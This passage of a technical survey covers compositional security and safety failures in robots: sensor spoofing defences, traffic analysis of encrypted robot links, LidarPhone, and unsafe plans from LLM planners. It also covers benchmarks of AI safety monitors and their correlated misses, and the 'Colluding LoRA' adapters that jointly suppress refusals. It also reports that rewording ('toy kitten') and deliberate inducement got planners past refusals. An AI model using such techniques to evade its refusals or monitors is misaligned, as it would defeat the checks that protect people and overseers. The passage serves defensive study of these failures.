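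Lidar can also be the source of false position data. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) demonstrates a direct attack on lidar positioning and presents a defence that compares lidar with inertial data and switches to inertial navigation when the two disagree. The defence detected the resulting errors with over 90% accuracy. Because inertial errors accumulate, a robot can use this fallback only for a short time.

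Drones and warehouse robots can't use lane markings, but another independent check may be easier for them. Software can predict a robot's movement from its control commands and compare the prediction with GPS. Shen, Luo and colleagues found that one such method was barely better than guessing on cars, where a deviation of half a metre can matter. It had worked on small drones, partly because an attacker may need to push a drone tens of metres off course. Four-legged robots need their own version, because they estimate movement from their joints and foot contacts instead of wheel rotations. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* found no fusion-based defence designed for them.

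*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for sufficient redundancy. In its model of a drone flying at constant altitude, the drone's state can be determined from any seven of its eight measurements. The safety filter can therefore tolerate an attack on any one measurement, provided an optimisation problem it solves during flight has a solution. But the drone's control unit normally derives these measurements from a single Kalman filter, so one false satellite signal could corrupt several of them.

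*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes using the outcomes of tasks to judge whether a robot's reported position is reliable, which is evidence that a team of robots has but a single car lacks. For example, if a robot that reports being next to a shelf repeatedly takes several minutes to reach it, the team's planner can stop assigning that robot work there, even if every position it sends passes the outlier check.

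## Private information leaked by encrypted links and ordinary sensors

A self-driving car's software combines several imperfect sensor readings to estimate the car's position more accurately than any one sensor could. An eavesdropper can similarly combine a robot's data streams, and may learn something private even when each stream reveals nothing on its own.

### A secret in two harmless parts

Suppose the secret is a single bit, $S$, which is 1 if somebody is at home and 0 if the house is empty. The robot generates a random bit, $X$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It then calculates $Y = S \oplus X$, where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. It sends $X$ to one company and $Y$ to another.

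| Secret $S$ | Random bit $X$ | $Y = S \oplus X$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither company can learn anything about $S$ from its own bit, because $X$ is just the result of a coin toss and $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not anybody is at home. But $X \oplus Y = S$, so anyone with both bits can calculate the secret. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $I(S;X) = I(S;Y) = 0$ but $I(S;X,Y) = H(S)$, the entire uncertainty about $S$.

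A privacy review that checks each data flow separately would approve both flows. Checking every pair isn't enough either, because the robot could split the secret into three parts, any two of which reveal nothing. An analyst can instead test only the largest collection of data each observer could obtain, since extra data never reduces what an observer can infer. That collection is hard to determine because companies merge, share data and suffer breaches.

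A shared identifier can have an effect similar to splitting a secret by coin toss, which real robots rarely do. Suppose a vacuum cleaner reports to its manufacturer that session 4821 covered a room with a hospital bed, without giving an address. A billing service receives the address of session 4821, but no details of the rooms. Each record meets its own privacy rule, but together they reveal where a sick person lives.

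### Recognising movements through encryption

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually leaves its size, direction and timing visible. Traffic analysis uses these to infer private information. In *Can You Still See Me?*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) tried it on a teleoperated robot, which a person controls from a distance.

The researchers connected a small robot arm, the uArm Swift Pro, to a laptop through an emulated network. TLS, the protocol that also protects websites, encrypted the traffic. An eavesdropper could record packets but not decrypt or change them. The arm made seven kinds of movement: along the X, Y or Z axis alone, along any two axes at once, or along all three.

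The laptop sent its commands in G-code, a text format for controlling machines. These commands vary in length. For example, "G0 X10" has 6 characters, while "G0 X10 Y10 Z10" has 14. Common TLS ciphers add a fixed number of bytes to a message, so the encrypted versions would still differ by 8 bytes. The packet rate didn't help the eavesdropper, because every movement produced about two packets per second.

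For each packet, the researchers recorded the time, several measures of length, the delay before the acknowledgement, and the amount of data still unacknowledged. They fed 16 such features into a neural network with one hidden layer of 108 neurons and an output for each kind of movement. They used 60% of the samples for training and 20% each for validation and testing.

The network identified single movements with about 60% accuracy, while random guessing among the seven movements would be right about 14% of the time. It did better on warehouse workflows made up of several movements, recovering 97% of pushes and pulls, 88% of packing operations and 84% of pick-and-place operations. Shah and colleagues argue that an eavesdropper can miss some of the movements and still recognise the workflow.

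When Shah and colleagues added a network delay of 100 milliseconds, their classifier identified every movement correctly, and packet loss also made it more accurate. This is odd, because delays unrelated to the movements should make them harder to tell apart. They suggest that the delay increased the differences in timing between movements. But packet time was the classifier's most important feature, so if they recorded each movement in a separate session, the classifier may partly have been identifying sessions instead. The near-perfect figures therefore seem less reliable than the general finding, which later work supports.

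Neither TLS nor the controller is defective. The controller sent the right commands promptly. TLS kept the message contents secret, and its specification does not require it to hide message size or timing. In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, an operator who relies on TLS to keep a workflow secret assumes that the link reveals nothing, but TLS guarantees only that outsiders cannot read the contents.

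The breach disappears if the controller and arm use a private cable, or if TLS carries only packets of uniform size at a uniform rate. Removing TLS would make the breach worse. Like the lidar in the self-driving car, TLS works but provides less protection than the designers expected.

### A better classifier and other targets

In *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023; appeared at a security conference in 2025), Tang, Barradas and colleagues studied a Kinova Gen3 arm that follows scripts. They recorded it performing each of four actions 50 times: picking up and placing an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key. They assumed that the eavesdropper owned an identical robot and knew that the arm performed only these four actions.

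Methods designed to identify websites worked poorly. Two reached about 70% accuracy, and two that used deep learning were barely better than guessing, probably because 200 recordings were too few to train them. These methods also missed the order and spacing of the commands. For instance, the arm presses a switch by closing its gripper and then making two quick movements, but it picks something up by closing the gripper and later opening it.

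Tang and colleagues therefore took the traffic pattern of a single command and slid it along each recording. At every position $n$, they calculated

$$(x * h)[n] = \sum_m x[m]\,h[n-m],$$

where $x$ is the recorded traffic and $h$ is the pattern. A peak indicates that the command probably occurred there. They gave the number, length and spacing of these peaks to a classifier, along with general statistics about the traffic, and it identified 97% of the actions. The result is impressive for so few recordings, but accuracy would probably fall if the arm also performed actions that the eavesdropper had never seen.

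A robot with a planner in the cloud sends encrypted traffic to a language model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses packet sizes, directions and timing to infer which model is answering, what category of prompt it received, and what task a group of cooperating AI agents is performing. An attacker can do this without access to the robot. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) describes a neighbour who listens to a household's encrypted Wi-Fi and infers from the activity of different devices that someone is cooking, working from home or receiving visitors.

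### Which robots receive a message

Deng and colleagues found that ROS 2 traffic also leaks information when SROS2 encrypts it. When a node publishes a message, DDS sends a separate copy to each subscriber. The copies come from the same network address, have similar lengths, and leave at almost the same time. An eavesdropper can therefore work out which nodes subscribe to the same topic.

Suppose a hospital robot's camera sends bursts of nearly identical encrypted packets to a navigation computer and a recorder, and then a third address starts receiving them too. An eavesdropper on the network cannot see the pictures but can tell that another program is now receiving them. Unlike the leak from SROS2's overly detailed permissions files, this one doesn't require access to any robot's files.

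DDS delivers messages as designed and encryption protects their contents, but the combination reveals subscriptions that SROS2 is meant to hide. The private broadcast encryption that Deng and colleagues proposed would prevent this leak only if DDS also delivered every message to every robot.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that DDS also exposes participants' identifiers and the available topics during discovery, when programs first find each other, even with security on. An eavesdropper can collect such data without joining the network. The monitoring tool in *ros2probe*, for example, works from captured packets and does not appear in DDS's own list of participants.

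### A distance sensor that picks up speech

Many robot vacuum cleaners use lidar to map a home, and an owner might accept one because it has no microphone. In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner* (2020), Sami, Dai and colleagues showed that the lidar could pick up sound. Their attack, LidarPhone, works because sound from a loudspeaker makes nearby objects vibrate, such as a dustbin or a takeaway bag (NUS's account of the work, *Robot vacuum cleaners can be used by hackers to ‘spy’*, 2020). The vibration slightly changes the strength of the reflected laser light, and software can recover part of the sound from those changes.

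*Poster Abstract* (Sami, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes using a Xiaomi Roborock to recover digits, such as those of a credit card number, from the sound of a conference call. The researchers collected more than 19 hours of speech and music from a computer speaker and a television soundbar. A classifier identified spoken digits with about 91% accuracy and music with about 90%.

*Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (2025), a paper on recovering speech from the sensor in a computer mouse, lists LidarPhone's sampling rate as 1.8 kHz. That rate captures only frequencies up to 900 Hz, so much of the detail in speech is missing. Telling ten digits apart is much easier than transcribing a conversation, so the 91% accuracy on digits doesn't measure how well LidarPhone could transcribe one.

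LidarPhone does not pass the three-part test as the researchers demonstrated it. The Cyber Post (2020) reports that an attacker would first have to overwrite the vacuum cleaner's firmware, and firmware under an attacker's control does not meet its specification. But suppose the manufacturer, not realising that lidar can pick up speech, allows a diagnostics program to upload raw lidar readings and forbids it to upload audio. The lidar and the program could then both meet their specifications while the robot sent recognisable speech out of the house.

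The researchers' main recommendation was to switch the lidar off whenever it stops rotating. A rotating laser returns to the same spot only a few times a second, too seldom to pick up speech. The switch should be in hardware, because an attacker who can replace the firmware could disable a software switch.

### Sending more of the scene than the task needs

A robot that relies on a cloud service for perception may reveal private information to the service itself. If the robot asks the service to find a cup, it may send a picture that also shows medicine, letters and a person in the background. Encryption protects the picture in transit, but the service has to decrypt it. Gong and colleagues describe work by Antonazzi and colleagues in which the robot obscures private details in each image before sending it, while keeping the details needed to detect objects.

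The camera, the encrypted link and the cloud service may all meet their specifications here, but the robot still breaches any household requirement that outsiders receive only what the task needs. The same camera causes no such breach when it works with a detector on the robot, so this case counts as a compositional risk unless the camera program's specification already required it to remove unnecessary details.

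Sending a map instead of pictures may not protect privacy much. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) compared three kinds of map in simulated household scenes. A metric map kept real positions and distances, a normalised map removed absolute position and scale, and a topological map recorded only which places were connected. None included object names. A simulated robot completed all 1,000 test journeys with each map, and the routes were equally efficient.

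The maps differed greatly in privacy. An attacker received a distorted copy of a map and had to match it to one of 20 scenes, which random guessing would do 5% of the time. The attacker succeeded in 97.0% of cases with the metric map, 78.2% with the topological map and 53.2% with the normalised one. Removing all distances therefore protected the household less than just removing the scale. In a second set of simulated houses, the topological map was the more private of those two, so designers can't assume that either is generally safer. (The distorted copies came from the same original map. Matching two separate scans of a real home would probably be harder.)

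Xu and Ayday also tried to infer whether a home contained objects they classed as private. They measured success by macro-F1, a score averaged over the possible answers, where 1 is perfect. An attack that used only part of the information in the metric map scored 0.405, worse than always giving the most common answer (0.444). An attack that used the whole map scored 0.928. An evaluator who tried only the weaker attack would have approved the map, even though the stronger attack could usually infer whether private objects were present.

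### Cases in commercial robots

The best-documented recent leak from a home robot came from an ordinary security flaw. In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then connected to them with his own device's security token. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. He could have watched live video from other people's homes. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that DJI has issued a fix.

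According to DroneXL (2026), the fault was in DJI's message broker, a server that passes messages between the robots and the cloud on named topics. The broker checked whether a user had logged in but had no access rules for individual topics, so any logged-in user could subscribe to all of them. As with the visitor who told a robot to unlock the back door, the system confirmed an identity and then granted too much access. But the broker was supposed to control access to topics, and an engineer could have found the fault with two test accounts and no robot. The case fails the first and third conditions. The broker software may have worked as its supplier documented, but DJI's configuration of it was defective.

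Humanoid robots have similar weaknesses. Gong and colleagues cite *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a security teardown, among works showing that telemetry, video and software update services can expose sensitive information about a robot. If a telemetry program sends such data by itself, the leak does not meet the third condition, as with the vacuum cleaner whose mapping program uploaded floor plans.

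The iRobot Roomba i7 is a better example of compositional risk, although the evidence comes from an experiment rather than a known attack. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) identified traffic patterns for several cleaning events by passive eavesdropping. Some of these patterns also held in a completely different smart environment. The patterns could reveal when a household had scheduled a cleaning, when someone used the app, and whether someone was at home to remove the dust bin. As in the robot arm experiment, the leak does not depend on a fault in the encryption or the robot's software.

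### What the defences cost

Engineers can make traffic more uniform, remove private details from data before it leaves the robot, or not send the data at all. The measured drawbacks of these defenses vary greatly.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tor, an anonymity network (Shah and colleagues) | Recovery of workflows fell from 84–97% to 45–51% | Irregular delays of up to about a second |
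| Padding packets to multiples of 800 bytes (Tang and colleagues) | Accuracy fell from 97% to about 70% | About 700% more data |
| Sending packets at a nearly constant rate (Tang and colleagues) | Accuracy fell to 31% | Data overhead of 478 times |
| Sending a target's region instead of its name (Xu and Ayday) | Score for inferring the type of target fell from 1.000 to 0.077 | Task success of 99.5% |
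| Sending coarser obstacle shapes (Xu and Ayday) | Score for inferring the type of object fell from 0.704 to 0.556 | Collision-checking score fell from 1.000 to 0.950 |

The only countermeasure Shah and colleagues tested was Tor, which sends data in equal-sized cells through a series of relays. The eavesdropper still recovered about half the workflows, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. Tor's delay of up to a second might be acceptable for scheduling a warehouse robot, but not for a surgeon operating with a robot.

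Tang and colleagues found padding weak because it leaves the timing visible. Sending packets at a constant rate hides the timing too, but it can delay messages the arm needs promptly. Suppose every packet must be 100 bytes and the robot has a 900-byte message to send. At one packet every 10 milliseconds, the nine packets take 90 milliseconds, but the arm's control loop runs every millisecond. The researchers' scheme would avoid the delay by sending the long message whole, which reveals its size. At one packet every 0.1 milliseconds, the message takes only 0.9 milliseconds, but the link has to carry 10,000 packets a second even when the arm is idle.

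Tang and colleagues consider the 478-fold overhead impractical, but robot commands are small. An arm that normally sends 100 packets per second, each of 100 bytes, uses 0.08 megabits per second, so the defence would require about 38. A wired network could easily carry that for one arm, but a fleet sharing a wireless network probably could not. The remaining accuracy of 31%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, may come from the total duration of each action, which the scheme does not hide.

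Removing details at the source can require much less overhead. Once the robot has identified the object it needs locally, the navigation software can work with a region of the room, without the object's name. Xu and Ayday caution that the rest of the exported data can still reveal other facts about the home. In *RoboShape*, Baser and Sozen (2026) trained a model to compress lidar scans while discarding private information such as a room's function. The compressed data were 87.5% smaller and retained 98.7% of their usefulness for recognising objects, but the ability to predict private attributes fell by only 39.3%.

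For robots that need video, *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) describes a method that conceals sensitive objects as the robot works. It succeeded in 97% of cases on average across videos of different lengths. In one demonstration, the guaranteed probability of privacy for the whole operation was 0.81, which allows a 19% chance that something private becomes visible at some point. Gong and colleagues describe a proposal to discard unnecessary information optically, before the sensor digitises it, so no recognisable picture ever exists. An attacker who takes over such a robot has no such image to recover, but the owner also cannot use the sensor for a new task that requires one.

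Processing everything on the robot removes the link to the cloud but requires a more powerful computer or a smaller model. Private information can still leak if maps later leave the robot in logs, and processing times may still reveal something to other programs on the robot. *Shape and Substance* (2026) found that some vision-language models take noticeably different times to process images of different proportions, and that a program without special privileges can measure the difference. A robot's camera normally produces images of the same proportions, so this leak probably matters most when the software crops out individual objects before passing them to the model.

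## A language model joined to a robot body

A robot that uses a language model as its planner usually has two safeguards. The model's developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests, and the robot's engineers have programmed the motion controller to respect joint limits and avoid collisions. Both can work as specified and still protect less than the owner expects, because neither necessarily checks whether an action is dangerous in the room where the robot is working.

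Gong and colleagues observe that harmfulness is relatively well defined for a model that only writes text. A swinging robot arm, however, may be safe in an empty workspace but hazardous near people. Feng and colleagues add that text guardrails alone do not check whether an action suits the robot's joints, hardware and surroundings.

A safeguard trained on text can also depend heavily on wording. *HELP* (2025) describes a household planner that refused to move an object called a "kitten" because it could not manipulate living creatures. When the researchers wrote "toy kitten" instead, the model started planning. It would presumably also have planned to move a real kitten if someone had called it a toy.

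People have also deliberately induced models to plan physical actions that safeguards would stop them from describing in text. In some cases that Gong and colleagues review, the model refused in its text output, but the robot acted anyway.

### A pot of soup

The two safeguards can fail together without an attacker. Suppose someone asks a home robot to put the soup on the dining table to cool. The planner returns a sensible plan: grasp the pot by both handles, carry it to the table, set it down and let go. The pot weighs 3 kilograms, which is within the robot's 5-kilogram limit. The controller moves the robot slowly and keeps it at least half a metre from a toddler, who is standing by the table and holding the edge of the tablecloth. After the robot leaves, the toddler pulls the cloth and brings down the soup.

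| Safeguard | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Whether the request is harmful | Polite and ordinary |
| Planner | Whether the steps achieve the goal | They do |
| Motion controller | Joint limits, speed, load and collisions | All acceptable |

Nothing checked whether a child could reach the pot afterwards. The same instruction, plan and motions would have been harmless if the toddler had been asleep upstairs.

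This failure is compositional if the supplier promised only that the planner would refuse harmful requests and produce workable plans. In that case, the planner and the controller both meet their specifications. Neither could cause the failure alone, since the planner only writes text and the controller doesn't decide where to put a pot. But if the supplier promised plans that are safe in the room as described, the planner is defective, and an engineer could find the fault without a robot by describing the room to the model and reading its plan.

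### Four claims about physical safety

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that many such failures come from mismatches between language, perception and physical action, and that neither language-model security nor traditional control-system security alone explains them. The paper is a survey with no experiments of its own, and the evidence for its four main claims varies.

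The best-supported claim is that a decision can be logical and match the user's intent but still be physically unsafe. Ma and colleagues cite SAFEL and EARBench, two benchmarks in which language models wrote coherent plans that contained physical hazards. They attribute this partly to training data, since text that mentions pushing or lifting rarely gives the contact point, force or friction.

Ma and colleagues also claim that the same action can have very different consequences in different physical states. Pushing a cup 10 centimetres is harmless in the middle of a table but breaks the cup if it starts 5 centimetres from the edge. This is ordinary mechanics and hardly needs an experiment. But they then argue that checking an action before execution is "fundamentally insufficient", which seems too strong. A rule against pushing cups within 30 centimetres of an edge would cover every starting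 position, as long as nobody moves the cup or the table between the check and the push.

There is less evidence that small errors grow as they pass around the loop of perception, decision and action. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots became much worse at identifying the object to grasp when something partly hid it. This shows how an error starts, but not that it grows. The self-driving car whose position error grew exponentially under a GPS attack is better evidence, although it had no language model.

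Feedback can also shrink errors. If each cycle multiplies an error by $k$, a 10-centimetre error falls to 0.6 centimetres after four cycles when $k = 0.5$, but grows to 51 centimetres when $k = 1.5$. Finding out whether a particular robot amplifies its mistakes therefore requires measurement.

Finally, Ma and colleagues claim that safety does not compose over time or across layers. For layers, they give mainly a theoretical argument. The language model chooses the goal $g$ that scores highest for following the instruction, the motion planner chooses the cheapest path $\tau$ to that goal, and the controller chooses the commands $u$ that follow the path best:

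$$g^* \in \arg\max_g U(g), \qquad \tau^* \in \arg\min_\tau J_{\text{plan}}(\tau \mid g^*), \qquad u^* \in \arg\min_u J_{\text{ctrl}}(u \mid \tau^*).$$

None of these three scores need include physical danger. Information is also lost between layers. The soup robot's controller receives a path to the table, but the path does not indicate that the pot is hot or why that matters. This convincingly explains how safety can be lost when components are combined. Like Spera's theorem, however, it does not show that safety must be lost, and engineers can include physical danger in the scores or pass on the missing information.

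Ma and colleagues cite SafeMind, a benchmark in which individually acceptable actions added up to a violation over a long task. Two other benchmarks from 2026 provide more detailed evidence.

### Ordinary instructions that lead to dangerous plans

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks. They used a language model to create the tasks from household-robot datasets, a database of social norms and records of injuries treated in US emergency departments. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed automatic checks.

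In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Placing it on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach, while placing it in a drawer is safe. The model's input includes the child's position near the table, but not the rule that makes the table dangerous. A program then works through the plan and adds a fixed amount to a danger counter $d$ whenever the plan takes a risky action $a$ in a state that meets the danger condition $c_a$. The plan is safe if it reaches the goal with $d = 0$. The program gives the same verdict every time, unlike a language model acting as judge.

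In November 2025, the researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of them, but its plans were dangerous for 28.3%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its valid plans was dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each model avoided danger, whether or not its plan would work. Across 18 open models, the share of workable plans, $F$, ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share that avoided danger, $I$, ranged only from 38% to 57%. The share of plans that were both safe and workable was close to $F \times I$.

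As a result, a better planner can also produce more dangerous plans that the robot can carry out. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, had $F = 0.5\%$ and $I = 41.4\%$, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B had $F = 52.5\%$ and $I = 52.0\%$. The larger model produced far more safe plans, but the rate of plans that are both workable and dangerous, roughly $F(1 - I)$, also rose from 0.3% to about 25%. A poor planner is fairly harmless because the robot cannot carry out most of its plans.

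The 28.3% figure probably overstates the danger in typical tasks, because the researchers selected tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. But the task descriptions were unusually tidy. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the rate of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge single actions with how well they plan whole tasks. Nine models first judged whether each of 1,000 actions was safe in a described room, then planned 243 household tasks, such as microwaving a slice of potato, in rooms with about 12 potential hazards each. The microwave might contain a metal spoon, the plate might be dirty, and one of the potatoes might be past its date. Every task had at least one safe solution, and the models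 received a complete text description of the room, so errors in visual perception cannot explain their mistakes.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe and successful plans, basic prompt | Same, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

The better prompts included examples of safe plans and written safety guidelines. For Gemini and Claude, the best prompt also told the model to look for hazards in its first plan and revise it. That extra step made GPT-5 mini's plans safer, but the model completed so many fewer tasks that its combined score fell from 53.1% to 48.1%.

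The gap between the first two columns is partly an effect of the test. The question about single actions reminded the model to consider safety, but the basic planning prompt did not. Longer tasks also offer more chances to make a mistake. A model with an independent 91.8% chance of handling each hazard correctly would get through 12 hazards without a mistake only $0.918^{12} \approx 36\%$ of the time. Qwen3 32B did better than that, with up to 51% of its plans free of hazards.

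The hazards left at the end of a task are stronger evidence that a series of safe steps can be unsafe as a whole. In 62% of Gemini's unsafe tasks, the robot left something like a stove burner on when it finished. Turning on a burner to boil a potato is safe, and so is each later step. The plan is dangerous because it never turns the burner off, so a monitor that checked actions one at a time could approve all of it.

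### Asking a second model to check the plan

A second model could instead review the complete plan, or the instruction and a picture of the room, before the robot moves. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models do this. Each of its 1,512 scenes is safe by itself and comes with two instructions that both sound harmless. In one living room, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set the curtains on fire.

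The 13 models in the main comparison approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. They gave both instructions the same verdict in 70% of scenes, usually approving both, and judged both correctly in 24.1%. Random guessing would get both right about as often, but would give matching verdicts in only about half of scenes. According to an automated audit, the explanations for about four-fifths of the missed hazards did not mention the crucial object, such as the curtains.

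Most of the images were computer-generated. On 50 real photographs, a slightly larger group of models judged both instructions correctly about half the time. After Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Ministral 8B, on 2,418 examples, its score on new examples from the same benchmark rose from 10.2% to 90.8%. Training therefore seems able to correct the weakness, at least for hazards similar to those in the training data.

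Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, found the opposite error. Nearly all of the 11 models they tested reported hazards in more than half of the kitchen scenes where the researchers had added none. The results may differ because these models had to look for hazards in a scene, while those in GuardianBench had to judge an instruction. An operator who chose a monitor based on one test could badly misjudge how it would behave in the other.

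Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also had a second copy of the same model warn the planner about hazards. With these warnings, Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with 32.5% of hazards, up from 19.7%. Its rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for misuse of appliances but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for fire hazards. Many hazards remained even when the warning was correct, so a monitor probably needs to be able to stop the robot as well as advise the planner.

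Even an accurate monitor adds little if it misses the same hazards as the planner. Suppose each misses 10% of hazards. In general, the rate at which both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.1 \times 0.1 + c,$$

where $c$ is the covariance of their misses, which is positive if they tend to miss the same hazards.

| Pattern of misses | Both miss | Planner's misses that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
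| Never the same hazards | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 1% | 90% |
| Some hazards are hard for both | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| Always the same hazards | 10% | 0% |

The third row assumes that one hazard in ten is hard, that each model misses 55% of the hard hazards and 5% of the others, and that their errors are independent within each group. Each model still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same hazard more than three times as often as they would if all their errors were independent. A supplier could truthfully advertise the monitor in any of these rows as 90% accurate. The operator needs the figure in the last column, and measuring it requires testing the monitor on the planner's mistakes.

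There is good evidence, though not from robots, that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those with the same developer or underlying architecture. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model interpreted a teammate's behaviour. All three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

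The combined error rate may still be low. If each copy erred 10% of the time, all three would be wrong in 0.1% of cases with independent errors, and in 0.5% to 1.9% at the measured ratios. Using different models helped only somewhat. In one comparison, four different Claude models were all wrong in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of the strongest one. Mixing models removes the errors that come from using identical copies, but some cases are difficult for every model.

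### Monitors with different weaknesses

Gong and colleagues propose "asymmetric monitoring", in which engineers choose a monitor that does not share the planner's weaknesses. They are particularly concerned about attacks, because a manipulated input that fools one language model may also fool a second one assigned to check the first. They offer no design, but some recent monitors take a similar approach.

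*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a vision-language model, which checks whether the task is progressing, with a statistical detector of erratic actions. In a test with a robot closing a box, the combination detected every failure, but false alarms rose to 13%. False alarms often increase when either monitor can stop the robot, because each adds its own.

Another monitor, *OGAM* (2026), tracks which object a vision-language-action model is attending to. Across four models, it stopped 87–100% of failing runs and 3–5% of successful ones. In most of the failures it didn't catch, the model attended to the right object but the arm missed it. A touch sensor in the gripper could presumably detect many of these.

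Both monitors check whether the robot completes its task, not whether the result is dangerous. A robot that puts hot soup exactly where the planner specified counts as successful, even if the soup could burn someone there.

Physical-constraint checks differ sharply from a language model. Ma and colleagues describe three kinds of physical safety: kinematic safety keeps the joints within their limits, dynamic safety limits torques and contact forces, and task safety prevents harm to people and property. Engineers can check the first two with measurements and equations, which the wording of an instruction does not change.

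One common tool is the control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive or zero in safe states. The controller modifies any command that would break the condition $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$, where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a constant. For example, if $h$ is the distance to a stationary person minus half a metre and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.3 metres per second when it is 0.8 metres away and 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. At half a metre, it can come no closer. This would stop the soup robot from hitting the toddler even if the planner had sent it straight at the child.

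It would not stop the robot from leaving the pot within reach. Ma and colleagues point out that a controller can satisfy every constraint while carrying out an unsafe goal. An engineer could add a rule that hot objects must stay a metre away from children and from any cloth they could pull, but the software would then have to recognise heat, children and tablecloths. Somebody would also have to think of a similar rule for every other danger. One method that Ma and colleagues review translates safety rules from natural language into formal constraints, but it relies on rule libraries written by experts. Some dangers, such as DESPITE's example of a delivery robot interrupting a church service, have no obvious physical measure.

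Feng and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the checks on meaning and context, also testing plans against physical constraints, and adding safeguards that can block a command during execution.

These checks may still rely on the same camera. If that camera misses the toddler behind the tablecloth, the planner, the second model and the distance limit will all treat the room as empty, however different their designs. A thermal sensor above the table could detect the child without the camera.

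## Add-on skills and model adapters that pass inspection one at a time

An engineer who has tested a planner and its monitor together may have to repeat the tests when someone extends either one. Developers often extend them with add-on modules from public repositories, where scanners usually inspect each module by itself. Most of the evidence on combining these modules comes from language models and software agents, not robots.

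### Adapters, skills and robot modules

An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For example, a developer can train an adapter to improve a model's mathematics without altering the original weights. A widely used method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, but an adapter of rank 32 can change all of them using only 262,144 numbers.

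A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code and reference files, that an agent loads when a task requires it. One skill might read a calendar and another send messages. An agent often uses several skills in the same session, so text or files from one can become input to another.

Modules appeal to robot makers because they can add an ability without changes to the rest of the robot stack. A customer who buys a robot to fetch things, for example, may later want it to clear tables. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robot architecture built around modules called Embodied Capability Modules. Each contains skills, optional models and tools, a description of what it needs, and a list of the permissions it requests. The owner can add or remove modules while the robot is running. In simulation, a Franka arm used them to prepare dumplings, clean a table and fetch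 objects.

A separate layer of AEROS checks every requested action against the module's permissions and the robot's own limits. In a test of 1,800 requests, it blocked all the invalid ones and allowed all the valid ones. Qin and colleagues point out that this result follows directly from the rules. The test therefore shows that they implemented the rules correctly, but not that the rules are sufficient.

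They also argue that safety in AEROS is compositional because the same central rules apply to every module. This is true of rules such as a speed limit, which no combination of modules can break. But the central rules cannot prevent dangers that nobody has written into them. Suppose a cooking module may switch on the hob, and a cleaning module may spread a wet tea towel on any clear, flat surface. Each request passes the permission check, so the robot could spread the towel on a hot glass hob.

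### Two adapters that suppress refusals together

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, showed that two adapters that each preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests can suppress those refusals when combined. One adapter improved the model's imitation of Shakespeare and the other its mathematics. Ding deliberately trained them to collude, so the experiment doesn't show that honest developers produce such pairs by accident.

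The weight changes add up because people commonly merge adapters by simple addition. If $W_0$ is a table of original weights and the adapters change it by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, the merged model uses

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2.$$

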